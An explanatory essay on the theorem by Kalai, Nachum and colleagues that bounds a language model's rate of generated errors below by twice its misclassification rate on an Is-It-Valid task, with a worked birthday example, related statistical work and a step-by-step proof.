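# How errors in generated text follow from errors in classifying text as valid

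## The claim and the background it needs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes generate statements that sound right but are false, which researchers call hallucinations. The usual explanations blame false or outdated training text, prompts with no true completion, or the generation of text one word at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave an explanation that needs none of these. They proved that a model trained on error-free text will still generate errors wherever it cannot tell valid text from erroneous text.

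The claim compares two uses of one model. People ordinarily use a language model to generate text, but they can also use it to judge text: look up how probable the model makes a given statement, and accept the statement if the probability clears some threshold. A judge of this kind makes mistakes in both directions, rejecting some valid statements and accepting some erroneous ones. By the theorem, the share of errors in what the model generates is at least about twice the share of cases it gets wrong as a judge. In the authors' short form:

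(generation error rate) ≳ 2 × (IIV misclassification rate)

IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid", the task of judging whether a text is valid. Half the test cases are samples of valid text and half are errors picked at random. If a model gets 10% of those cases wrong, we should expect at least about 20% of its own output to be erroneous. The wavy line in the inequality sign stands for "about", because the exact bound subtracts two corrections from that 20%. The first is the size ratio, which is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of erroneous ones. The second is the calibration gap, which measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text it learned from. If either correction is large, the lower bound can drop to zero, and the theorem then rules out no error rate.

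### Errors and hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues begin by asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. Each answer had the right form but made-up content, which is roughly how OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations: "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

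The theorem covers more than hallucinations. It divides a set of plausible outputs into a valid set V and an error set E, and the person applying it can choose any division. E might contain misspelt sentences, which makes the theorem about spelling, or plausible falsehoods, which makes it about hallucination. Abstentions, such as "I don't know", count as valid. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound covers this too, because if the training text is all true, nothing in it can ground a factual error.

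This generality requires someone to define the line between V and E, and every output must fall on one side of it, so a paragraph with one wrong date counts as an error. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the earlier paper from which this work grew, said they studied an idealised world of clear-cut facts because the field has no clear agreement on what counts as a hallucination. The later theorem makes the same idealisation.

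### What pretraining aims at

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every possible text, with the probabilities adding up to one. The model generates text by sampling from this distribution. Commercial chatbots go through several stages of training. The theorem is about the base model, written p̂ ("p-hat"), which comes out of the first stage, pretraining, where a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. That text comes from a training distribution, p, and the theorem assumes that p gives errors zero probability.

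That assumption favours the model, because real training text contains plenty of errors and half-truths. Kalai and colleagues say one may expect even higher error rates with such text, which is reasonable, but their proof doesn't cover it.

A base model normally builds its probabilities one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one). Kalai and Vempala had already pointed out that, ignoring the computation required, this format does not limit which distributions over texts a model can represent. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so any distribution over texts is also a next-word predictor, and vice versa. The autocomplete format therefore does not by itself explain hallucination, even though some date has to follow the words "Adam Kalai was born on" whether or not the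 model has any information about the date. The 2025 theorem therefore does not refer to next-word prediction or to the transformer, the network design that most current models use. Particular architectures may well add further errors.

Statisticians call the goal of pretraining density estimation: from samples of an unknown distribution, produce a distribution close to it. The standard measure of closeness is cross-entropy,

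L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

that is, the average over training text of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text. Lower is better, and minimising it amounts to making the observed text as probable as possible.

Suppose, for example, that only two texts exist, A and B, and A makes up three quarters of the training distribution. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has a cross-entropy of 0.56 (using natural logarithms), the lowest possible. An even split gives 0.69, and assigning 0.99 to A gives 1.16. A model that assigns all the probability to A has infinite cross-entropy, because B occurs in the training distribution but has probability zero under the model.

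To achieve low cross-entropy, a model must assign some probability to every text that might occur, including texts absent from its training sample. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the consequence with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a place named Salumeria. Such sentences are common in real text, and a phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program invents such sentences, nearly all of them will be false. The same distribution is used for both prediction and generation, and what makes it good at predicting text can make it unreliable for generating text.

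This is still only an intuition. Kalai and Vempala note that most language models give every string a positive probability and therefore hallucinate with positive probability, which matters little if that probability is tiny. A useful result has to quantify the rate, and the 2025 paper derives its number from classification.

### Classification, and what a reduction proves

Binary classification is the task of sorting cases into two groups, such as spam and legitimate mail. A learning program trains on correctly labeled examples and then labels new cases. Its misclassification rate is the share of new cases it labels wrongly. If the two groups are equally common, tossing a coin gets about half the cases wrong, so a rate near one half means the program has learned nothing useful.

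Some sorting tasks stay hard however good the program is. OpenAI gives the example of pet photographs. An algorithm trained on millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" can learn to tell cats from dogs. If each picture is labelled with the pet's birthday instead, the algorithm cannot learn to predict birthdays, because nothing in a picture reveals them. This task has 365 groups rather than two, but the difficulty is the same. A missing pattern is only one of the reasons classifiers fail, a subject researchers have studied for decades.

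Pretraining does not look like classification, because the training text consists only of positive examples and nobody labels the sentences true or false. To connect the two, Kalai and colleagues use a reduction, a standard device for proving that one problem is at least as hard as another. For example, anyone who can sort a list of numbers can find its median by reading off the middle entry. Finding the median therefore cannot be harder than sorting, and a proof that medians were hard to find would also prove that sorting was hard.

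In the theorem, generating corresponds to sorting, and judging corresponds to finding the median. Applying the threshold to any base model's probabilities turns the model into a judge. If the model rarely generates errors and the two corrections are small, the judge must be accurate. It follows that when the corrections are small, a model that is a poor judge must generate errors, and the inequality gives the minimum rate. Known causes of misclassification can therefore help explain errors in generated text. Kalai and colleagues believe that a reduction from this kind of labelled learning to density estimation is new.

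The theorem gives a lower bound on how often a model generates errors but no upper bound, so a model that classifies text well may still generate errors. The classifier in the theorem is the model's own probability with a cut-off applied, so a separate fact-checking program, however accurate, would not change the inequality. Kalai and colleagues write that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them "in some sense", and whether that is the ordinary sense of "harder" is disputed.

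### Three models that never err

Fitting a model to text does not always produce errors; if it did, a proof might be short. Santosh Vempala, a Georgia Tech computer scientist and one of the four authors, raised this difficulty in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025). He said the theorem means roughly that a model that cannot distinguish valid from invalid text will hallucinate. He then said this cannot be true as it stands, since a model could output "I don't know" every time.

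That model has a generation error rate of zero. So does a model that recites a document picked at random from its error-free training text, and so does a model that matches the training distribution exactly, p̂ = p. All three are legitimate probability distributions, so any proof that base models err has to allow for them and explain why pretraining does not produce them.

Cross-entropy rules out the model that always abstains. That model gives probability zero to nearly everything people write, so its cross-entropy is infinite, like that of the model in the toy case that put everything on A. The reciting model scores very well on the training documents, but its cross-entropy on the distribution they came from is also infinite, because it gives probability zero to the next new document. An exact copy of the training distribution would have the lowest possible cross-entropy, but Kalai and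 colleagues observe that learning the distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

The theorem holds for every base model, including these three, because its correction terms account for them. Abstaining and reciting both produce a calibration gap large enough to cancel the floor on errors, but pretraining tends to make that gap small, for reasons that need a separate argument. The exact copy has no calibration gap, but it also makes very few mistakes when used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, so there is hardly any floor to cancel. The floor does apply to a model with a small gap that has not learned to tell all the valid statements from the erroneous ones, which is the case that matters in practice.

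The conclusion is therefore narrower than "hallucinations are inevitable". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system is useful but models the distribution of text poorly. OpenAI's post also calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain. However, in *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, Vempala told Georgia Tech's news service that they are inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are consistent only if his is about base models, to which the 2025 paper limits its claim.

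### From the first theorem to the *Nature* article

The work began with a narrower result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala circulated in 2023 and presented in 2024 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. They considered arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in the other data, such as what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch. They proved that a calibrated model hallucinates such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data, less some corrections. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If half of all posts about people's lunches occur once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

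That theorem had gaps, several of which its authors acknowledged. It covered only text generated without a prompt, so it did not address answering questions. It made no allowance for abstentions. It also gave no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, although invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of the period. Outside researchers have since worked on the same framework. For example, *Innovation* (2026) replaces the share of unseen facts with a quantity that depends only on the model and its training data.

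The paper of 4 September 2025, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, added prompts and abstentions to the analysis and, more importantly, linked errors in generation to errors in classification. It treats the earlier result as the special case in which the classifier fails because the facts have no pattern, and it extends the analysis to errors with different causes, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

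The second half of the paper is about why hallucinations persist through the stages of training after pretraining. It argues that most tests of language models reward only accuracy and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so models score better on average by guessing.

The journal version leads with that second argument. *Nature* put the article online in April 2026 under a new title, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations", and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) cites it as volume 653, pages 1047 to 1051. The title no longer refers to where hallucinations come from. Georgia Tech describes the new research as focusing on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and on a remedy called "open rubrics", in which a model would be told in advance how a test scores its answers. Georgia Tech credits the 2024 paper with the finding that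 some hallucinations are statistically unavoidable. A reader who knows only the *Nature* title or the university's account could easily miss the inequality about classification. The September 2025 paper sets out the inequality and its definitions, first for a model without prompts and then for a model that answers prompts.

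## The Is-It-Valid problem and the classifier inside a language model

When there are no prompts, the Is-It-Valid problem involves only a finite set X of plausible texts, each in either the valid set V or the error set E. A function f gives the correct answer to "is this text valid?", which is + for every text in V and − for every text in E. A classifier should reproduce f as closely as possible.

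How often it succeeds depends on the test cases, and Kalai and colleagues choose these with a coin toss. On heads, the test case is a text from the training distribution p, which contains no errors, so the correct label is +. On tails, it is an error picked at random from E, with the same chance for each, so the correct label is −. The test distribution D therefore gives a text x the probability

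D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is in V, and D(x) = 1/(2|E|) if x is in E,

where |E| is the number of errors. Common valid texts come up often, rare ones rarely, and a valid text that p never produces does not come up at all. All errors are equally likely. A classifier that gives every text the same label gets half the cases wrong.

In the paper's examples, "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid and "There is 1 G in CAT" is an error. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error. A reader can check the spelling and the letter counts from the text alone, but not the birthdays.

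### Turning probabilities into labels

The classifier f̂ compares p̂(x), the model's probability for a text x, with a fixed threshold:

f̂(x) = + if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, and f̂(x) = − otherwise.

The IIV misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that f̂ and f disagree on a text drawn from D. Because D is half valid texts and half errors, err_iiv is the average of two rates. The missed-valid rate is the share of valid test cases that the classifier labels as errors, and the accepted-error rate is the share of random errors that it labels valid.

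The threshold 1/|E| is the probability each error would get if a model put all its probability on errors and spread it evenly. The classifier accepts a text only if the model gives it a higher probability than that. Since the probabilities add up to one, fewer than |E| texts can pass. If an error is above the threshold, the model generates it more often than a random draw from E would, and less often if it is below.

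### Adding prompts

Most uses of a language model begin with a question or an instruction. In the version with prompts, a test case is a pair (c, r) of a prompt and a response, and each prompt has its own valid responses V_c and erroneous responses E_c. We first draw the prompt from a distribution μ that describes how often people ask each thing, then toss the coin. On heads, we draw the response from the training distribution for that prompt, p(r | c), and on tails, we pick a random member of E_c. The earlier version is the special case where the only prompt is empty.

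Both halves of the test draw their prompts in the same way, so the prompt alone gives no clue to the label. The classifier now uses p̂(r | c), the probability of the response given the prompt, so its decision no longer depends on how often the prompt comes up. In the version without prompts, the classifier could accept wrong statements because their subject was popular. Suppose that X consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, and that 1% of the model's output concerns one celebrity whose birthday it has not learned. There are 364,000 wrong statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Spread evenly over 365 dates, the 1% gives each statement about the celebrity a probability of 1/36,500, about ten times the threshold, so the classifier accepts all 365 of them.

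With prompts, the threshold is 1 divided by the smallest |E_c|, so the prompt with the fewest erroneous responses determines the threshold for every prompt. If every prompt is a question about a birthday, the threshold is 1/364. Adding one question about the day of the week, which has six wrong answers, raises it to 1/6 for the birthdays too. Adding a single true-or-false question raises it to 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the classifier then rejects everything and err_iiv is exactly one half, however good the model is. Kalai and colleagues handle questions with very few wrong answers in separate theorems.

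### A model asked for birthdays

The running example uses the version with prompts. Each prompt asks for one person's birthday in a fixed format, such as "3 July", so each date can be written only one way. We ignore 29 February, which leaves 365 possible dates, of which one is true and 364 are errors. The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know" (IDK). Every response in the training data is the true date, so p gives the true date probability 1 and IDK probability 0.

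The model has learned some people's birthdays and puts all its probability on the true date when asked about them. For everyone else, it has no information and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It never abstains, because its training data contain no abstentions. People whose birthdays it has learned account for 80% of the prompts. Because this is a share of prompts, a few hundred celebrities might make up most of it. Kalai and colleagues construct a learner of this kind in an appendix. It memorises every answer in its training data and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers to every other question.

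The threshold is 1/364, or about 0.002747, and 1/365 is about 0.002740. Every date for an unknown person therefore falls just below the threshold, and the classifier labels all of them errors, including the true one. The test cases are of four kinds:

| Test case | Share of test | Model's probability | Label from the classifier | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True date, known person | 40% | 1 | valid | yes |
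| True date, unknown person | 10% | 1/365 | error | no |
| Random wrong date, known person | 40% | 0 | error | yes |
| Random wrong date, unknown person | 10% | 1/365 | error | yes |

The missed-valid rate is 0.20 and the accepted-error rate is 0, so err_iiv = 0.10. The classifier is also wrong about IDK, which it labels an error because the model gives it probability zero. That mistake doesn't affect err_iiv, because IDK never appears in the training data and so never appears on the test.

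The result doesn't depend on the tiny gap between 1/365 and 1/364. If we lowered the threshold to just under 1/365, the classifier would accept every date for an unknown person. The missed-valid rate would drop to 0, the accepted-error rate would rise to 0.20, and the average would again be 0.10. More generally, suppose the classifier accepts m dates for an unknown person, and each of the 365 dates is equally likely to be the true one. It then misses the true date with probability (365 − m)/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability m/365. These probabilities add up to one, so their average is one half for any m. Kalai and colleagues use the same observation in their proof about arbitrary facts. Because unknown people make up 20% of the prompts, no rule for accepting dates has an expected err_iiv below 0.10.

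### What the set-up assumes

Kalai and colleagues say they assume for simplicity that the set of plausible texts is finite, but their definition of D also requires it. Under D, every error is equally likely, which is impossible if there are infinitely many errors, since 1/|E| would be zero. The assumption is mild because there are only finitely many texts of any given maximum length.

Labels contain no noise, meaning that each pair of prompt and response has one correct label and every training example is valid. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, keeps these definitions and compares the situation to sorting pictures of dogs and cats, a task learning theory can study without deciding what to do with a picture that contains both. The definition can't count an answer as an error if nothing in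 the prompt or the response makes it wrong. In an example from the 2025 paper, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones.

Kalai and Vempala had already defended working without noise, noting that algorithms should tolerate noisy data but lower bounds should be proved in the simplest, cleanest setting. That reasoning justifies the clean labels, but the version with prompts also assumes that the training data are dialogues whose prompts come from the same distribution μ that the model later faces. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it does not hold.

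The uniform choice of errors matters most, because neither people nor models make mistakes uniformly. If a popular website misreports someone's birthday, that date will appear far more often than the other 363 wrong ones, but the IIV test gives it the same weight as each of them. A uniform choice is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers, since nobody has a reason to favour one wrong date over another. For other kinds of text, much depends on which errors E includes.

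Suppose, for instance, that the error set for each person also contains a misspelt copy of every wrong date, and that the model never misspells anything. There are now 728 errors per prompt, so the threshold falls to 1/728. The model gives each correctly spelt date for an unknown person a probability of 1/365, which is above the threshold, so the classifier accepts them all and no longer rejects any true dates. For unknown people, it also accepts the correctly spelt half of the random errors, which makes err_iiv equal to (0 + 0.20 × 0.5)/2 = 0.05. The same model generates just as many wrong dates as before, but its IIV misclassification rate has halved, and so has the main term of the lower bound.

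Kalai and colleagues offer a way round this, though they introduce it for another purpose. They note that their theorem still holds if we put nonsensical strings in a third group, which never appears on the test but counts as erroneous when the model generates it. If we move the misspelt dates into that group, the threshold returns to 1/364 and err_iiv to 0.10. Anyone applying the theorem can therefore choose which errors to test, and should choose a set that makes the test hard, because including errors that any model avoids only makes it easier. In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a talk at Stanford, Haupt (2025) thought the paper had made a good case that the two correction terms are small, but was less sure how convincing its case was that the classification itself is hard.

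### What a learner gains from labelled errors

So far err_iiv has measured the classification errors of a finished model. Showing that it must be large requires treating IIV as a learning problem, in which a program is trained on labelled examples before it is tested. Kalai and colleagues use a training set with the same make-up as the test, half valid texts and half random errors, each correctly labelled. The valid half is ordinary pretraining data, but pretraining provides no comparable set of labelled errors.

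An IIV learner can always ignore the errors in its training data, pretrain a language model on the valid texts, and apply the threshold. It can therefore do at least as well as pretraining does on the same valid texts. So if no IIV learner can get below a certain misclassification rate, no pretrained model can either.

Labelled errors help more with some subjects than with others. A few labelled misspellings may reveal a rule that covers thousands of words. For a stranger's birthday, one labelled error rules out one date and leaves 364. It would take 364 different errors about the same person to identify the birthday by elimination. A realistic training set would contain few errors about any one person, so the learner would do hardly better than the base model.

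### Separating data from noise

Statisticians had linked density estimation to classification well before 2025. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed fitting a probability model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. Their method is meant for models that give only relative probabilities. Such a model might make one text twice as probable as another without giving either a definite probability. Making the probabilities add up to one would require summing over every possible outcome, which is often infeasible.

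The method avoids that sum. It mixes the observed data with noise from a known distribution and trains a logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs a probability, to separate the two. The classifier's score for an example is the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the noise's probability, so the classifier performs best only when the model's probabilities are right. Gutmann and Hyvärinen showed that the estimates converge to the true values as the amount of data grows.

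With equal amounts of data and noise, the trained classifier labels an example "data" when the model gives it a higher probability than the noise distribution does. If the noise is uniform over all plausible texts, the threshold is 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of plausible texts. When errors greatly outnumber valid texts, this is almost the same as the IIV classifier's threshold of 1/|E|.

Noise-contrastive estimation, however, solves a classification problem to obtain a probability model, which shows that density estimation is no harder than a certain kind of classification. Kalai and colleagues instead obtain a classifier from a probability model, which shows that density estimation is at least as hard as another kind of classification. Only this second result lets us infer a minimum rate of generation errors from classification errors.

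The noise differs too. In noise-contrastive estimation, it can include true sentences, but we must know the distribution it came from. IIV noise contains only errors, so producing it would require someone who already knows which plausible texts are false. For most interesting error sets nobody could run the test, and D is a device for the proof. In noise-contrastive estimation, practitioners can also change the noise if it is too easy to recognise. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* proposed a new way to choose it when the best choice was still an open question. IIV noise is by definition uniform over the errors, whether or not they are hard to recognise.

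### Evaluators and generators

In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguish a generator, which turns random bits into a sample from a distribution, from an evaluator, which returns the probability of a given output. Having one does not guarantee having the other. A language model can act as both, but the threshold classifier uses it only as an evaluator.

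In one example from Kearns and colleagues, a small circuit turns random input bits into output bits. Each output bit is 1 if at least one of the few inputs connected to it is 1, and several outputs may share an input. It is easy to generate a sample by tossing a coin for each input and working out the outputs. But finding the probability of a given output requires counting the input patterns that produce it, which Kearns and colleagues proved is as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Even so, they found an efficient algorithm that reconstructs the circuit exactly from samples.

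They also built a family of distributions that a learner can generate samples from but cannot evaluate. Each sample is a number that hides the result of a biased coin toss, and under a standard assumption from cryptography no fast algorithm can recover the result. But anyone can turn an old sample into a new one with the same hidden result. A learner that stores its samples can therefore generate new ones at very nearly the right rates, but it can't work out how biased the coin is, so it can't calculate how probable a given sample is. Naor's 1996 paper *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* gave an example of the reverse, a family for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but not a generator.

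The 1994 paper also contains a forerunner of the reduction. It considers strings of random bits followed by a label, which depends on whether certain secret positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. A fixed share of the labels is wrong. Given a good enough evaluator for such strings, we can predict the label of a new one by appending 0 and then 1 and checking which version is more probable. If predicting these labels is hard, as many researchers believe, learning the evaluator must be hard too. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) later proved a broader result for generators: an algorithm that could learn to sample from every distribution produced by small circuits would also solve a very general form of classification.

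These results make the 2025 reduction less novel than its authors believed, but they do not include it. In both earlier proofs, the distribution learner receives the labels as part of its data, whereas a base model sees only valid text. The earlier results also address only whether efficient learning is possible, and give no rate at which an imperfect model must generate errors.

Standard language models can both generate a text and evaluate its probability, since multiplying the probabilities of the words gives the probability of the whole text. Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound would be meaningful even if this calculation were slow, because p̂(x) is a definite number even if nobody can compute it. Speed does matter when misclassification has a computational cause. If no fast classifier exists for a task, we need to be able to compute a model's probabilities quickly before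 we can conclude that it must fail as a classifier. We don't need this condition for unknown birthdays, because even a slow calculation cannot supply the missing date.

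## The inequality, proved step by step

Kalai and colleagues first state the result for a model without prompts, as Corollary 1. For any training distribution p that contains no errors, and any base model p̂,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

On the left, err is p̂(E), the generation error rate. On the right are the IIV misclassification rate and the two corrections, the size ratio |V|/|E| and the calibration gap. The exact definition of the gap is

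δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|,

where A is the set of texts the classifier accepts. So δ is the difference between how often the classifier would accept the model's own output and how often it would accept training text.

Theorem 1 is the version with prompts:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − (largest |V_c|)/(smallest |E_c|) − δ.

The error rate is now an average over prompts, weighted by how often people use each one, and A contains the pairs of prompt and response for which p̂(r | c) is above 1/(smallest |E_c|). The size ratio is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and the two numbers may come from different prompts. For the birthday questions it is 2/364, since every prompt has two valid responses and 364 errors. Adding one prompt with 50 valid responses and at least 364 errors would raise it to 50/364, or 0.137, even if almost nobody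 used that prompt.

The paper proves only Theorem 1, which includes Corollary 1 as a special case. The argument is easier to follow without prompts.

### Four groups of texts

Let B be the set of texts that the classifier rejects, which are those with a probability of 1/|E| or less. Every text is either accepted or rejected, and either valid or an error.

| | Accepted (in A) | Rejected (in B) |
|---|---|---|
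| Valid text | no mistake | classification mistake |
| Error | classification mistake, and a generation error if sampled | generation error if sampled |

Reading off the table,

err = p̂(A∩E) + p̂(B∩E),

err_iiv = D(A∩E) + D(B∩V),

where D is the distribution of test cases and ∩ picks out the texts that belong to both sets. Accepted errors contribute to both lines, so we can compare their two contributions directly. What remains is harder to compare, because err counts rejected errors and err_iiv counts rejected valid texts. These are different texts, and the link between them runs through the calibration gap.

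### Above the threshold

Take any error x that the classifier accepts. It comes up on the IIV test with probability 1/(2|E|), because half the test cases are errors and all errors are equally likely. The model generates x with probability greater than 1/|E|, since otherwise the classifier would have rejected it. So x adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the IIV misclassification rate. Adding up all the accepted errors gives

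p̂(A∩E) ≥ 2 × D(A∩E).

This step doesn't require calibration or involve the training distribution. It can be very loose, because an accepted error may have a probability far above the threshold.

A change to the birthday example shows how loose the inequality can be. Suppose that everyone in it was born in June and that the model has learned this. When asked about a person whose birthday it doesn't know, the model gives each of the 30 June dates a probability of 1/30. This is above the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts all 30 dates, including the true one. The missed-valid rate is therefore zero, and because the classifier accepts only 29 of the 364 possible errors, the accepted-error rate is 0.20 × 29/364, or 0.016. But the model still generates a wrong date for 29 out of every 30 questions about people whose birthdays it doesn't know, so its error rate is 0.20 × 29/30, or 0.193.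 The bound is loose here because the proof counts each accepted error at the threshold probability, when its actual probability is about twelve times higher.

### Below the threshold

The valid texts that the classifier rejects form the set B∩V. Half the test cases come from the training distribution p, so 2 × D(B∩V) equals p(B∩V). Since p gives errors no probability, this equals p(B), the probability that a piece of training text falls below the threshold.

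The model's own probability for B cannot be much smaller. Both p and p̂ add up to one over A and B together, so whatever extra probability the model gives to A, it must take from B. That amount is at most δ, and therefore

p̂(B) ≥ p(B) − δ.

Valid texts can account for only a little of p̂(B). There are at most |V| of them below the threshold, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they hold at most |V|/|E|. The rest belongs to errors:

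p̂(B∩E) ≥ p(B) − δ − |V|/|E| = 2 × D(B∩V) − δ − |V|/|E|.

Adding this to the inequality for accepted errors gives Corollary 1.

Some of the training text consists of statements to which the model assigns a probability below the threshold, such as the birthdays of people it has no information about. A calibrated model must generate such statements about as often as they occur in the training text. But there are few valid statements below the threshold, and each has little probability, so most of the below-threshold statements the model generates are false.

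The threshold 1/|E| is a compromise between the two halves of the proof. With a general threshold t, an accepted error is more than 2t|E| times as likely in generation as on the test, so halving the threshold would reduce the factor from two to one. Raising the threshold would increase the factor, but valid texts below the threshold could then have a total probability of up to t|V|, and the size correction would grow in proportion to t.

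### The same proof with prompts

Let K denote the smallest number of errors that any prompt has, and k the largest number of valid responses. The threshold is 1/K. An accepted error r to a prompt c comes up on the test with probability μ(c)/(2|E_c|), which is at most μ(c)/(2K) because |E_c| is at least K. The model produces this pair with probability greater than μ(c)/K, which is still more than twice the test probability. The guaranteed ratio is larger for prompts that have more than K errors.

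Below the threshold, each prompt has at most k valid responses, each with probability at most 1/K, so their total probability averaged over prompts is at most k/K. The step involving δ is the same as before, except that p and p̂ are now distributions over prompt-response pairs. Kalai and colleagues need one threshold for all prompts because δ compares two totals taken across all prompts, which is why the size ratio combines the largest k with the smallest K.

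### The birthday model, step by step

In the original example, the model always gives the correct birthday for 80% of the prompts and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the other 20%. The only responses above the threshold of 1/364 are the correct birthdays for the first 80%, so no errors are above it. Both the model and the training distribution assign these birthdays a total probability of 0.80, so δ is zero.

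Below the threshold are the true dates of the unknown people, which make up 0.20 of the training distribution. The model also gives a total of 0.20 to responses below the threshold. The proof allows valid responses to hold up to 2/364 of that, and the remainder must be errors:

2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 = 0.1945.

The true error rate is 0.20 × 364/365 = 0.1995. The bound is 0.005 lower entirely because of the size ratio, which allows for two valid responses per prompt with probabilities right at the threshold. Here, "I don't know" has probability zero, the true dates of known people are above the threshold, and the true dates of unknown people have a total probability of only 0.20/365, or about 0.0005.

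Subtracting the calibration gap δ can also weaken the bound more than necessary. The argument is weakened only when the model puts more probability above the threshold than p does, so the proof needs p̂(A) − p(A) with its sign, which the absolute value in δ discards. Suppose that, for the people whose dates it has learned, the model gives the true date probability 0.90 and spreads 0.10 over the other 364 dates. The classifier's labels do not change, so err_iiv is still 0.10. But p̂(A) falls to 0.72 while p(A) stays at 0.80, which makes δ equal to 0.08. The bound in Corollary 1 subtracts this and guarantees an error rate of only 0.1145. If we keep the sign, we add 0.08 instead and get 0.2745, very close to the true rate of 0.2795. Kalai and colleagues kept the absolute value in *Nature*, which gives a weaker but still correct bound and makes little difference when the gap is tiny.

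### One model, or all models

Corollary 1 holds for any base model, and Kalai and colleagues write that it "immediately implies" errors in all base models on inherently unlearnable facts. That sentence contains two claims, and the proof above establishes only one of them.

We turn a single model's probabilities into a classifier and use that classifier's mistakes to bound the same model's error rate. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test cases because someone stopped its training too early, more training may lower both its misclassification rate and the rate of errors in the text it generates. The proof doesn't rule out another model having an err_iiv of zero, in which case the bound would not imply that that model makes any errors.

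A lower bound on the error of all models requires a further premise, that no classifier obtainable from the data does well. The inequality does not establish this premise, so Kalai and colleagues supply it in two ways.

One way is through the design of the model. Fix a family of models, such as all the settings of one network's parameters, and consider every classifier that comes from applying any threshold to any member of the family. Let opt(G) be the lowest IIV misclassification rate among them. Each model's own classifier belongs to this collection, so its err_iiv is at least opt(G), and

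err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − (largest |V_c|)/(smallest |E_c|) − δ

for every model in the family. More data would not help, because opt(G) already refers to the best member.

The other way is through the data, and it is the one that applies to the birthday example. A sufficiently large network could represent everyone's birthday correctly, so its opt(G) would be zero, but the correct parameter setting cannot be determined from the training data. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues make this precise with what they call the "key trick". If a person is absent from the training data, the finished model cannot depend on that person's birthday, so we can treat the missing birthdays as drawn at random after training ends. By the count in the previous section, the classifier then gets on average half of the test cases about these people wrong, whichever dates it accepts.

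So if absent people account for 20% of the prompts, every learning algorithm has an expected err_iiv of at least 0.10. An algorithm could still guess correctly for a few people. To prove that such luck is unlikely to matter, the supplement first shows that no single unseen question is likely to make up much of the total. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of many small independent quantities is likely to be from its average.

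Even this universal version keeps the term δ. If an algorithm answers "I don't know" to everything, its err_iiv is one half, because the classifier rejects every true date. The classifier accepts all of the algorithm's output and none of the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound is 1 − 2/364 − 1, just below zero. The floor therefore applies to every reasonably calibrated model trained on these data, whatever its design, but not to every possible model.

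### Removing the calibration gap

When each prompt has exactly one valid response and abstaining is not an option, as on an ordinary multiple-choice test, δ is unnecessary. Kalai and colleagues prove that some threshold t then exists for which

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × err_iiv(t),

where C is the smallest number of choices that any prompt offers and err_iiv(t) is the misclassification rate with t as the threshold.

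This proof is quite different from the main one. If the threshold t is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the classifier accepts each response with the same probability that the model gives it. On average, the classifier therefore misses the correct answer as often as the model fails to generate it, so the missed-valid rate averages err. The accepted-error rate averages at most err/(C − 1), because the test spreads its wrong answers over at least C − 1 possibilities. Halving the sum of these two averages and rearranging shows that the bound holds on average across thresholds, and at least one threshold must do no worse than the average.

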